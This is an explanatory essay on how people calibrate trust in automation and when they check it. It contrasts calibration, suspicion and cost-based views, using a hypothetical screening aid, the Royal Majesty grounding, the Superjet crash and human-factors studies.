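# Trust calibration and suspicion in the use of automation

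## Two ways to deal with a machine that is sometimes wrong

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Most of it is right most of the time, and its users have to decide how much to rely on it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have often treated this as a problem of trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research and described cases where people relied on automation too much or too little. Some crews kept relying on an autopilot or a navigation system as it led them into an accident, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

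A user has two ways to deal with a machine that is sometimes wrong. One is to work out how trustworthy it is and rely on it to that extent. The other is to treat its outputs as suspect and look for signs of fault, often while still relying on it.

Suppose a screening aid sorts 1,000 items a week, letting some through and stopping others, and gets 20 wrong. Ruth and Daniel both work with it. Before relying on the aid, Ruth sorts a batch by hand and compares her answers with the aid's. She leaves the work to it only when she is satisfied with the results. Daniel relies on the aid from the first morning and watches for signs that it has failed, such as a stopped item that looks harmless or a whole shift in which the aid stops nothing.

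Both habits are sensible, but they call for different evidence. Ruth wants to know the aid's error rate, which takes many cases to learn. If she picks 50 items at random and sorts them again, she should expect to find one error, and there is about a 35% chance that she will find none. If she keeps checking, she will learn that about 98 answers in 100 are right, but not which 20 of this week's 1,000 answers are wrong. Daniel wants to find those 20. A single odd item may be enough evidence for him, and he can spot it without knowing how good the aid is overall. But he will miss any error that leaves no visible sign.

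### Trust, reliance and checking

Reliability is the share of cases a system gets right, and it is meaningful only for a stated kind of case under stated conditions. The aid makes 20 errors on 1,000 items over the week, so its overall reliability is 98%. If all 20 errors fall among 100 items from a new supplier, its reliability is 80% on those items and 100% on the rest. The 98% is still correct, but it is of little use to whoever handles the new supplier.

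Earlier writers defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a kind of behaviour. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They use a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude, while reliance, which means acting on what the system does or says, is a behaviour. Workload and a person's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance, so defining trust as reliance makes it impossible to separate the effect of trust from theirs.

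Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means trusting it less than that. If Ruth expects one error a week from the aid, she overtrusts it, and if she expects 200, she undertrusts it. Researchers call the match between trust and capability "calibration". Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but that word is more useful for the stronger, settled expectation that a system will fail or mislead.

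Checking means comparing an output with evidence from outside the system. It takes time and attention, and people may do it whatever their level of trust. Ruth may trust the aid fully and still re-sort 50 items a week because her employer's rules require an audit. Daniel may come to distrust the aid but keep using it because nobody can sort 1,000 items a week by hand. Lee and See point out that operators may also trust a system and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

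*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, which it calls "dependence". On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so the more trusting users were not reliably the ones who depended on the automation more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. People therefore do rely more on a better machine, but a trust questionnaire will exaggerate the increase. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* similarly describes the link as generally positive and widely variable in strength.

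Trust and reliance can differ partly because the same circumstance can lower one and raise the other. *Transparent systems, opaque results* discusses what happens when a diagnostic task gets harder. The aid makes more mistakes, and users who notice them may trust it less. But users also find the task harder, so they may rely on the aid more, even deferring to it when their own judgement would have been better. Someone who measured only reliance might conclude that trust had grown.

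People who put more trust in an automated system's performance seem to look at it less often. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern by combining data from three eye-tracking experiments. It found no such relation for trust in how the automation worked or in the purpose its designers had for it. The evidence is a correlation from three experiments, and looking at a machine is not the same as checking it, because a person may see only what the machine reports about itself.

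Some researchers include attention in their definition of reliance. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, counts a driver's reduced monitoring of the road as part of relying on the car. This makes sense for a car that takes over the monitoring as well as the steering, but it works badly as a general definition because it excludes cases like Daniel's, who relies on the aid and watches it closely.

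Complacency, the last of the basic terms, means checking less than the likelihood and consequences of error warrant. A user who never checks the screening aid is complacent if a wrong answer could let a weapon onto an aircraft, but not if it would only cost a few pennies. Complacency in this sense depends on how a user behaves given the stakes, and should not be inferred from a person's general attitude to machines. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure "complacency", meaning people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected. One experiment is not enough to establish that trusting people are better monitors, but it does show that a trusting disposition and poor monitoring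 need not go together.

### Misuse: the *Royal Majesty*

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways in which reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who will have to work with the result. Abuse, they say, can promote both misuse and disuse.

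The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a well-documented case of misuse. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) gives the history. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna separated. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from heading and speed without allowing for wind, current or sea. Its display showed the change with the letters "SOL" and "DR", but nobody on the bridge took them in. The autopilot's program could not detect the change either. Nobody noticed the error for more than 34 hours, while wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest. On the evening of 10 June, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody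 was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers did a lot that resembled checking. On the master's orders, they plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour. But they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart matched the console and, as the NTSB put it, the plotting "in no way verified the validity of the GPS data". They also relied on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS had also switched to dead reckoning, using the same gyro and speed inputs, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm did not sound.

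The ship had an independent source, a Loran-C receiver, which calculates its position from the signals of radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers' readings twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked them.

Outside evidence did reach the bridge. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about when and where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He did not confirm it by eye because the GPS and radar displays led him to think he didn't need to. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. When lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, the second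 officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

The NTSB suggests that 3½ years of good service may have led the officers to believe that a second source of position was unnecessary. Ruth's method went wrong here because the officers applied a record earned with a working GPS antenna to a condition it did not cover. They were also poorly placed to use Daniel's method, because it is hard to watch for a failure without knowing it is possible. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, the NTSB pointed to the officers' lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning mode and noted that the owner had bought none of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The official finding of probable cause accordingly includes the company's training and the design of the bridge system alongside the officers' "overreliance".

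### Disuse: false alarms and the Superjet

According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which often occur because the designers ignored the base rate, that is, how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that 10 of the screening aid's 1,000 items are dangerous. The aid stops 8 of them, misses 2, and also stops 18 harmless items. It makes 20 errors, so its reliability is still 98%. But 18 of the 26 items it stops are harmless, so for a user who deals only with stopped items, the aid is wrong about seven times in ten. That user may well begin to wave the stopped items through. Something similar seems to have happened on the Washington subway, where dispatchers had been ignoring 9,000 alarms a week before a crash that killed nine people, according to a New York Times report quoted on barfblog.

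Crews can also dismiss a warning that is correct. On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the terrain warning system told the crew to pull up 38 seconds before impact, then repeated "avoid terrain" six times. The captain assumed its database was at fault and switched the system off. Simulations suggested that the crew might have escaped if they had responded within 24 seconds of the first warning.

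*Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013), which is based on the official report, adds that the warning system was working properly and that the captain had been lead test pilot for its certification. It mentions no history of false alarms. A few minutes earlier, the captain had been showing the terrain display to a guest in the cockpit and had remarked that terrain was not a problem. The display probably showed flat ground because the aircraft was then pointing towards the sea. The crew's chart also gave only limited terrain information.

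The captain accepted the system's picture when it matched what he believed and rejected its warning when it did not. Rejecting the warning was disuse, but low trust in the system as a whole does not describe it well. He doubted the warning and thought of another explanation for it, but he did nothing to test that explanation, and the pilots did not speak to each other for the next 20 seconds.

### What divides the three views

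The disagreement is over what Daniel is doing when he looks for faults.

On the calibration view, he simply trusts the aid less than Ruth does. Trust runs from low to high, people look for faults when their trust is towards the low end, and a person's trust should match the aid's 98% reliability. Lee and See come closest to this view, since they hold that trust can exceed, match or fall short of a system's capabilities.

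According to the suspicion view, Daniel is in a distinct state of mind in which he withholds judgement and considers that something hidden may be affecting the outputs. A person could be in this state whether they rate the aid's reliability high or low.

According to the costs view, Daniel should look for faults only when missing an error would be worse than spending the effort to look. Neither trust nor suspicion should decide this.

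The three views differ most clearly when Ruth and Daniel both correctly believe that the aid is right 98% of the time. The calibration view gives neither of them a reason to check more than the other. On the suspicion view, they may still differ if something has made Daniel wonder why the errors occur. On the costs view, Daniel should check more if a mistake on his items could put a weapon on an aircraft, while a mistake on Ruth's leads only to a refund. A manager who finds that Daniel checks too little could show him the aid's true error rate, give him grounds for suspicion, or make each check easier. The three views disagree about which of these should work.

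People look less at automation whose performance they trust. The calibration view predicts this eye-movement result, but so does the costs view, because a person who expects few errors has less to gain from looking. The result therefore doesn't show which view is right.

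## The view that trust should match reliability

On the calibration view, Ruth uses her trust to decide when to rely on the aid, because she cannot re-sort 1,000 items every week or study its code. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand completely and when situations arise that no procedure covers. If Ruth trusts the aid too much, she will leave it work that it does badly, and if she trusts it too little, she will do work by hand that it does better. Her trust should therefore match what the aid can do, and should be low if the aid is bad.

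Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace this line of research to 1987, when Bonnie Muir published a model for calibrating people's trust in decision aids. Muir borrowed from research on trust between people. According to Lee and See, she argued in 1987 and 1994 that trust in a machine grows in stages, as trust in a partner does. People first find their partner's behaviour predictable, then consider the partner dependable, and finally have faith in them. Lee and See kept the aim of calibration but gave a fuller account of what trust should match and where it comes from.

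### Learning how reliable the aid is

Suppose Ruth starts with no opinion about the aid, in the sense that every reliability from 0% to 100% seems equally likely to her. Statisticians write this starting point as a Beta(1,1) distribution. It has the same effect as having already seen one right answer and one wrong one. After *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones, the probability she should give to the next answer being right is

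(1 + *r*) / (2 + *r* + *w*).

Ruth re-sorts 50 items and finds that the aid got 48 right and 2 wrong. Her estimate is 49/52, or about 94%. This is lower than the true figure of 98%, partly because she started at 50% and partly because she found two errors, while a sample of this size contains one on average. The sample is also too small to give a precise estimate. Given what she has seen, there is a 95% probability that the aid's reliability is between 87% and 99%. If she re-sorts 1,000 items and finds 20 errors, her estimate will be 981/1,002, or 97.9%.

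For someone with Ruth's evidence, 94% is the right amount of trust. It is still undertrust, because undertrust means trusting a machine less than its actual reliability warrants, whatever the evidence suggests. Luck can therefore leave a careful person badly calibrated or a careless one well calibrated.

Lee and See think that such models are useful for working out how much trust is appropriate, but that they overstate people's ability to calculate and leave out feeling. People also judge a machine by its resemblance to others, by what colleagues say about it, and by how they feel when it does something unexpected. In a 1995 experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

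### When the average is right and the trust is wrong

Suppose 950 of the week's items are routine and 50 are unusual, and the aid makes 5 errors on the routine items and 15 on the unusual ones. Its overall reliability is still 98%.

| Items | Number | Errors | Reliability | Errors a user expects at 98% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 5 | 99.5% | 19 |
| Unusual | 50 | 15 | 70% | 1 |
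| All | 1,000 | 20 | 98% | 20 |

A user who trusts the aid at 98% on every item predicts the total number of errors exactly. But she trusts it slightly too little on routine items and far too much on unusual ones, where she expects one error and there are 15.

Lee and See name two qualities that a user's trust can lack, resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who would trust a 99.5% reliable machine at 90% and a 70% reliable machine at 85% has poor resolution, because a difference of about 30 points in reliability changes their trust by only 5 points. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a machine or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a user trusts different functions or modes to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, the user's trust follows changes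 in the machine's capability from moment to moment. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had little of either kind of specificity. They trusted the GPS receiver as a whole, and their trust did not change when it switched to dead reckoning.

Specificity is the calibration view's best reply to Daniel, who wants to know which 20 answers are wrong. If Ruth re-sorts the 50 unusual items, she will find 15 errors, three-quarters of the week's total, for a twentieth of the work of re-sorting everything, whereas she can expect to find only one error in 50 items chosen at random. She can do this without being suspicious, as long as she knows where the aid is weak and trusts it less there.

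Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, extend the point with an imaginary model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation of how the model works lets users see which kinds of case it tends to get right, they can reasonably trust it on those cases, although its overall accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than on trust in its general performance.

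Some evidence suggests that people can use this kind of knowledge. Lee and See report that Masalonis (2000) made people's trust in decision aids for air traffic control more appropriate by training them in how the aids' reliability varied with the situation. They also report a study by Wickens and colleagues (2000), in which pilots used an only partly reliable display that predicted aircraft movements. Knowing the display's limits helped the pilots divide their attention appropriately between its predictions and the raw data. The second result is more useful for the calibration view because it suggests that information about reliability can change how people check the automation.

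Finer distinctions need more evidence, though. Suppose the 50 unusual items include five each of ten kinds. If Ruth sees the aid get all five items of one kind right, her estimate for that kind is 6/7, or about 86%. But an aid that is only 70% reliable on that kind would also get all five right about one time in six. She would need weeks of results to tell the kinds the aid handles well from those it handles badly. She also has to recognise an item as unusual before she knows whether the aid has got it wrong. If the five errors on routine items have nothing visible in common, specificity will not help her find them.

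### Performance, process and purpose

So far, Ruth has judged the aid only by its record. Lee and See call this *performance*, meaning what the automation does now and has done in the past. It is one of three bases for trust that Lee and Moray identified in 1992. *Process* is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people use it as intended.

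Lee and See match these bases to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other. The match is loosest for purpose, because a machine has no intentions of its own. Lee and See say only that it embodies its designers' intentions.

Knowing an aid's process and purpose can help a user judge it in conditions that its record does not cover. If Ruth learns that the aid compares each item with pictures of earlier ones, she can expect it to do badly on items unlike any it has handled before. If she also learns that its designers built it for parcels, she has reason to doubt it on suitcases.

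According to Lee and See, people also infer one basis of trust from another. They may guess how a machine works from what it does, or how well it will perform from what its designers meant it to do. Research on trust between people suggests that trust with several bases is sturdier than trust with only one. Lee and See think this may help explain why trust in automation only sometimes survives a failure.

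### Why a user who stops relying may stop learning

Lee and See describe a loop in which trust affects how much people rely on a machine, and relying on it affects their trust. A person who trusts a machine uses it, sees what it does, and adjusts her trust accordingly. If she distrusts it, she is unlikely to use it, so she learns little about it and has no reason to trust it more.

Two hypothetical new users each sort 80% of items correctly by hand. Both try the aid on five items, then keep using it only if they expect it to be more accurate than they are.

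The first user sees five right answers and estimates the aid's reliability at 6/7, or 86%. She keeps using it. After another 200 answers, 4 of them wrong, her estimate is 202/207, or about 98%. The second user sees four right answers and one wrong one. Her estimate is 5/7, or 71%, so she goes back to sorting by hand. She never sees another answer from the aid, so her estimate stays at 71%. The two users differ only in luck. With an aid that is right 98% of the time, about one new user in ten will see an error in the first five answers.

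Lee and See expect real users to diverge in much the same way. A small difference in initial trust may lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to work by hand. The first operator's trust may then grow substantially while the second's declines.

How much a doubtful user can still learn about the automation's reliability depends on what it does. If it marks possible targets on a screen, she can ignore the marks and still notice how often they are right. If it controls a pump, she cannot work the pump herself and also see how well the automation would have done. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason trust did not fully recover when the automation became more reliable in a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray. Ruth's hand-sorted batch avoids the problem because it shows her how the aid performs before she relies on it.

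A user who relies on a machine may not learn about it either, because she has to notice its errors. Lee and See point out that people may monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust may keep growing even when the machine sometimes fails. Suppose Ruth stops re-sorting and notices only 2 of the 20 errors in a week of 1,000 items. She will count the other 18 as correct answers. If she started with no opinion, she will estimate the machine's reliability at 999/1,002, or 99.7%, which will seem like a good reason to look even less.

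### Muir and Moray's experiments

Much of the evidence for the calibration view comes from simulated factories. In 1996, Muir and Moray reported two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. The operators could leave the control task to the automation, which included a pump controller, or do it by hand, and they rated how much they trusted the automation.

The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Trust and use were highly positively correlated, with operators using the automation they trusted and preferring manual control when they distrusted it. The correlation was stronger than Patton and Wickens found on average across people in later studies, possibly because Muir and Moray's operators had a simple choice between automatic and manual control and faced few of the other pressures that affect reliance in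 a real workplace.

Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. The operators overreacted if trust should match only results, but they may have been right if it should also reflect process, since a harmless fault can reveal a weakness that will do harm under other conditions. Calibrating trust therefore requires deciding what it should match, which the term "reliability" alone does not specify.

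When operators came to distrust one function of a component, they also trusted another function of the same component less. Their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same system, or to other systems. This is roughly sensible, because two functions of one pump may well share a cause of failure, while a separate heater probably does not. It also shows that people can be fairly specific about what they trust without being trained to, at least at the level of whole components.

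Lee and See also conclude from Muir and Moray's experiments and a later study that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. Operators can learn to correct for a constant error. A machine that is always wrong by the same amount may therefore be more useful than one that is usually right but sometimes unpredictably wrong, even though the second would rank higher by percentage of correct answers.

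The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. This is the most important result for the dispute over Ruth and Daniel. If it holds generally, the calibration view can explain Daniel's fault-finding by low trust alone.

But a correlation between trust and monitoring does not show that trust controls monitoring. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with other tasks to do missed failures of highly reliable automation, and another in which operators whose only task was monitoring detected almost all the failures. Competing tasks can therefore lead people to miss failures regardless of how much they trust the automation. Even if people who trust a machine less tend to monitor it more, some may watch it closely without distrusting it, and Daniel could be one of them.

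Later attempts to repeat the research have had mixed results. Muir and Moray had found that faith mattered early in an operator's experience with the automation, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had predicted. Lee and See thought this was because the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it work. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee repeated the tasks with a newly programmed pasteurising plant and 12 male students, and later with engineering students. She found that dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's atlas of replications accordingly records a failed replication in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues,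 2022) also describes the earlier work as a failure to replicate and calls for further attempts.

That failure concerns the order in which trust develops, and the calibration view does not depend on that order. Jieun Lee also found that system failures, and the type of failure, could have relatively little effect on trust in the process-control tasks. This is a bigger problem for the view because it weakens the claim that any sign of incompetence reduces trust. Her experiments do support the broader idea that trust follows experience. Trust grew as people used the machine, and trust lost through a fault could recover when the machine then worked without error.

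### Trust that has the right cause

Suppose Ruth trusts the aid at 98% because its screens look professional. Her trust matches its reliability but would have been just as high if the aid had been right only 70% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues would call her trust *unwarranted* because, on their definition, trust in a machine is warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it.

They use the word "contract" for what a person trusts the machine to do, such as give correct answers or avoid discriminating between groups of people. A machine is trustworthy for a given contract if it can keep it. A user may trust a machine on one contract but not on another, which gives some support to the objection that trust is not one state with one ideal value.

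Their example of unwarranted trust is much like Ruth's. A developer with a large budget may produce both a better interface and a better model, so good interfaces and good models tend to go together. But the interface does not improve the model's predictions, and trust that comes from the interface is unwarranted even if the model never fails. Surface features do affect people's trust. Lee and See cite a study in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, while an informal one made it seem less so.

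Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring a person's trust, changing how trustworthy the machine really is, and then measuring the person's trust again. The experimenter could handicap the machine, improve its predictions, or replace it with one that is always right. The more the person's trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Ruth's employer, for example, could replace her aid with one that is right 70% of the time. If she still trusts it at 98%, her trust probably did not depend on the aid's reliability.

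Ruth could also fail this test because nobody tells her how the items turned out. Without that information, she can't notice the change, however sensible her habits are. A person can also pass the test and still have the wrong level of trust. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of someone who has low trust in a nearly perfect system and slightly more in a perfect one. That person's trust moves in the right direction but is still much too low. The best version of the calibration view therefore requires trust to be at the right level because of what the machine can do.

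Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways to gain such trust, which resemble process and performance. A user may find that the machine's reasoning fits her own idea of good reasoning, or she may see the machine do well in tests. The tests have to resemble the cases she will meet later. A trial on 50 routine items would give Ruth good reason to trust the aid on routine items but almost none to trust it on unusual ones.

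### How researchers measure calibration

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on appropriate trust, published between 2012 and June 2022. About 40% measured it by comparing a system's capabilities with what users said about their trust. About 26% used behaviour, and about 20% used both. The rest had no user study. Among the user studies, about a third measured trust only once, so they could not show whether it changed with experience. More than three-quarters involved some risk, but usually only of losing points or a bonus payment. Only one used a task that was itself dangerous, dismantling vehicle batteries.

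In a typical questionnaire study, people use systems that are right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time and rate how much they trust them. The ratings can show whether people trust better systems more, but it is hard to tell from them whether that trust is at the right level, because nobody knows what percentage corresponds to a 5 on a seven-point scale. Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, but this works only if both axes use the same unit. Researchers could ask Ruth how many of the aid's next 100 answers she expects to be right. That number would be easy to compare with the aid's reliability, but it would express a belief about the aid, and Lee and See define trust as an attitude that such beliefs help to form.

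Behavioural studies avoid this problem by counting decisions, most commonly the cases in which a person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. A user who accepts all the screening aid's answers would score 98%, even if she had no idea how reliable it was. A user who accepts its answers on routine items and rejects them on unusual ones would score only 96%, because she would reject 35 right answers along with the 15 wrong ones. Yet her trust follows the aid's reliability more closely than the first user's does. To score 100%, a user would have to know which individual answers were wrong, which is what Daniel is trying to find out.

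## The view that suspicion is a separate state of mind

Daniel may look for faults out of suspicion rather than low trust. He may agree with Ruth that the aid is right 98% of the time and still be suspicious of it when she is not.

In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) treated suspicion as a state of mind related to trust and distrust but distinct from both. They noted that human factors researchers had written a great deal about trust and distrust in automation but little about suspicion, so they reviewed work on it from psychology, management, marketing, neurology and several other fields and built one definition from it. A few months later, in *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models*, Bobko (2014) offered a first questionnaire for measuring suspicion.

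### Uncertainty, effort and intent

Bobko and colleagues count a person as suspicious only when three things are true at the same time: the person is uncertain, perceives that someone may intend harm, and is thinking harder than usual, for instance by coming up with other explanations for something that doesn't fit.

In *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation*, a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017) describe suspicious users as people who have not yet decided whether to trust a piece of technology. These users keep gathering and weighing information until they can decide. They also consider that the technology's developer, the organisation using it or a hacker may be turning it against them. This takes mental effort, so Calhoun and colleagues expected busy people to be less suspicious.

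Suppose Daniel notices that the aid has stopped none of the 100 items that came from a new supplier this week. It normally stops 26 items in 1,000, so he would expect it to stop two or three of these, though it would stop none about 7% of the time by chance. The supplier's goods may be harmless, the aid may work badly on unfamiliar packaging, or someone may have found out how to pack a dangerous item so that the aid lets it through. While Daniel keeps all these possibilities open and tries to decide between them, he is suspicious in the full sense. He is only puzzled if it never occurs to him that someone may be cheating the aid, and he is no longer suspicious once he becomes certain that someone is.

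Calhoun and colleagues describe everyday scenarios, written to measure how prone people are to suspicion, that make the same distinctions. In one, a computer starts to run slowly. A trusting person assumes it is probably nothing and carries on. Someone who tries to think of reasons for the slowness shows uncertainty and mental activity, while someone who worries about a hacker shows uncertainty and a perception of harmful intent. A paranoid person is certain that something is very wrong and shuts the computer down at once.

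Intent is the most debatable part of the definition. Nobody meant to harm the *Royal Majesty*. If one of its officers had wondered whether the GPS antenna was still connected, he would have been doing what the ship needed, but Bobko and colleagues would not call him suspicious. Nor would they call the captain of the Superjet suspicious, because he blamed a faulty database rather than a hostile person and seems to have had no doubt about it. Calhoun and colleagues had to warn participants in their experiment that enemy agents might have hacked the system, because an ordinary unreliable machine might not have suggested harmful intent. The definition therefore leaves out much of the fault-finding that matters in cockpits and on ships' bridges.

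Even so, one reason to treat intent separately is that Ruth can learn little about items chosen to beat the aid from a sample of ordinary ones. If a smuggler discovers that the aid passes anything packed in a coffee tin, he will use coffee tins, and the aid will pass them despite its 98% record. A user who has reason to think someone is trying to beat the aid should therefore give less weight to its record, even if the record is accurate.

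### How suspicion differs from distrust

A person who distrusts the aid expects it to fail or mislead, whereas Calhoun and colleagues describe suspicious users as suspending judgement until they know enough to decide between trust and distrust. They treat paranoia as exaggerated and irrational distrust, and distinguish it from suspicion because a paranoid person feels certain about the harm.

Suspended judgement is easy to mistake for moderate trust. A user who has watched an aid for years may know that it is right 84% of the time. Another user, who has just received a different aid, may think it equally likely to be right 98% of the time or 70% of the time. Both expect 84 of the next 100 answers to be right, so asking them how many they expect would not distinguish them. But the experienced user has almost nothing left to learn about her aid's overall reliability, while the new user could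 learn a lot from a few dozen answers.

The calibration view can account for this case by recording how sure people are as well as how much they trust the machine. Ruth's estimate of 94% after 50 items already had a range of 87% to 99%. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't show that suspicion is a separate state of mind. The argument that it is separate depends more on what suspicious people think about and what they do to resolve their doubts.

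Bobko and colleagues conclude from their review that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can help trigger it. The claim about distrust makes more sense if the distrust and the suspicion are about different things, since someone who distrusts a machine has already settled the question that a suspicious person leaves open. For example, Daniel may be sure that the new supplier is dishonest and therefore unsure whether to believe the aid's answers about that supplier's parcels.

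This view is also in some tension with how the calibration literature defines trust. Calhoun and colleagues say that trust involves an absence of uncertainty and is incompatible with suspicion, while Lee and See define trust as an attitude that people hold in uncertain situations. Both can be right if they mean different kinds of uncertainty. Ruth may be quite sure how good the aid is and still not know whether its next answer will be correct. But on Calhoun and colleagues' account, Daniel cannot trust the aid while he is suspicious of it. He can only rely on it, perhaps because he has no time to sort the items himself.

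### Consistently bad machines

Based on this definition, Calhoun and colleagues expected people to feel little suspicion of technology that performs consistently, even if it is consistently bad, because they have little reason to wonder what it will do next. They expected much more suspicion of technology that works only some of the time, because its users can't predict it and have to think about why its performance keeps changing and how to cope when it does.

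Low trust alone may not explain why people look for faults in a machine, because a user may have no need to examine one that is always wrong. If an aid has only two possible answers and always gives the wrong one, the user can do the opposite of what it recommends and sort every item correctly. An aid that is right half the time, apparently at random, is useless unless the user can find out what separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

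Calhoun and colleagues' experiment did not support the prediction, since the adviser that was always wrong aroused the most suspicion. One possible explanation is that consistency removes doubt about what a machine will do but not about why. A broken aid guessing between two answers would get ten in a row wrong only about one time in a thousand. Such a streak therefore suggests a systematic cause, and a user who has heard about hackers may well suspect sabotage. If so, Calhoun and colleagues gave too much weight to uncertainty about performance and too little to the appearance of intent.

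### Hoffman's objection to calibration

Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, object to the idea of calibration. They call it a metaphor that treats trust as a single state developing towards one stable, ideal value. They argue that people's trust in computers is more varied and changeable. It can collapse quickly under time pressure, after an obvious fault or when there are many false alarms, and it can be hard to restore.

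People also trust in different ways. Some accept what a computer tells them by default, because it came from a computer. Others want empirical reasons before they accept it. A user may also trust a system for certain tasks and goals but mistrust it for others. Hoffman and colleagues think this mixture is the norm in complex workplaces. They add that negative forms, such as mistrust and distrust, also vary and can be just as justified as trust.

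Ruth trusts the aid deliberately. A colleague who trusts it by default might also expect it to be right 98 times in 100, so a scale that records only the level of trust would give them the same score. But they would need different evidence before relying on the aid or giving it up.

Contingent trust is less of a problem for the calibration view. Lee and See's idea of specificity already allows for it, and a person can have two levels of trust in one aid without having two kinds of attitude toward it. It is therefore unfair to criticize Lee and See for assuming that trust has a single stable value, though the criticism is fairer when applied to researchers who ask people only once how much they trust a system.

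Hoffman and colleagues want users to know when and why to trust a system, and when and why to mistrust it. People learn this from hard cases, particularly those near the edge of the system's *competence envelope*, the range of tasks and conditions in which it performs well. Users who mistrust a system can refuse to rely on it or rely on it with caution. Relying with caution is close to what Daniel does, and it is hard to place on a scale from disuse to overreliance.

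Weather forecasters have said that they always look for both confirming and disconfirming evidence. If so, a recent loss of trust cannot be what prompts them to look. But it is hard to call them suspicious in Bobko and colleagues' sense, since a wrong forecast is not usually an attempt to hurt anyone. They may have learned that good forecasting requires this checking, much as Ruth's employer requires her to audit 50 items a week. They may also check less often than they say they do. Their account is better evidence that looking for faults can be a professional habit than that it comes from a separate state of mind.

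### Trust and distrust together

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed in *Trust and distrust* that a person can trust and distrust the same party at the same time. They were writing about relationships in general, but researchers have since applied the idea to computers. In their review *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) contrast this two-dimensional model with the older one, in which trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. In the two-dimensional model, both are low when people know nothing about each other. As people have more dealings, they gather reasons to trust and reasons to distrust, and may end up with many of one kind or of both.

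Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, a preprint that applies the idea to AI, distinguish low trust from high distrust. Trust comes from expecting the other party to do something beneficial, and a person without that expectation lacks hope and confidence. Distrust comes from expecting harm, which makes a person wary and vigilant. Someone with high trust and high distrust pursues the opportunities a relationship offers while continually monitoring its risks.

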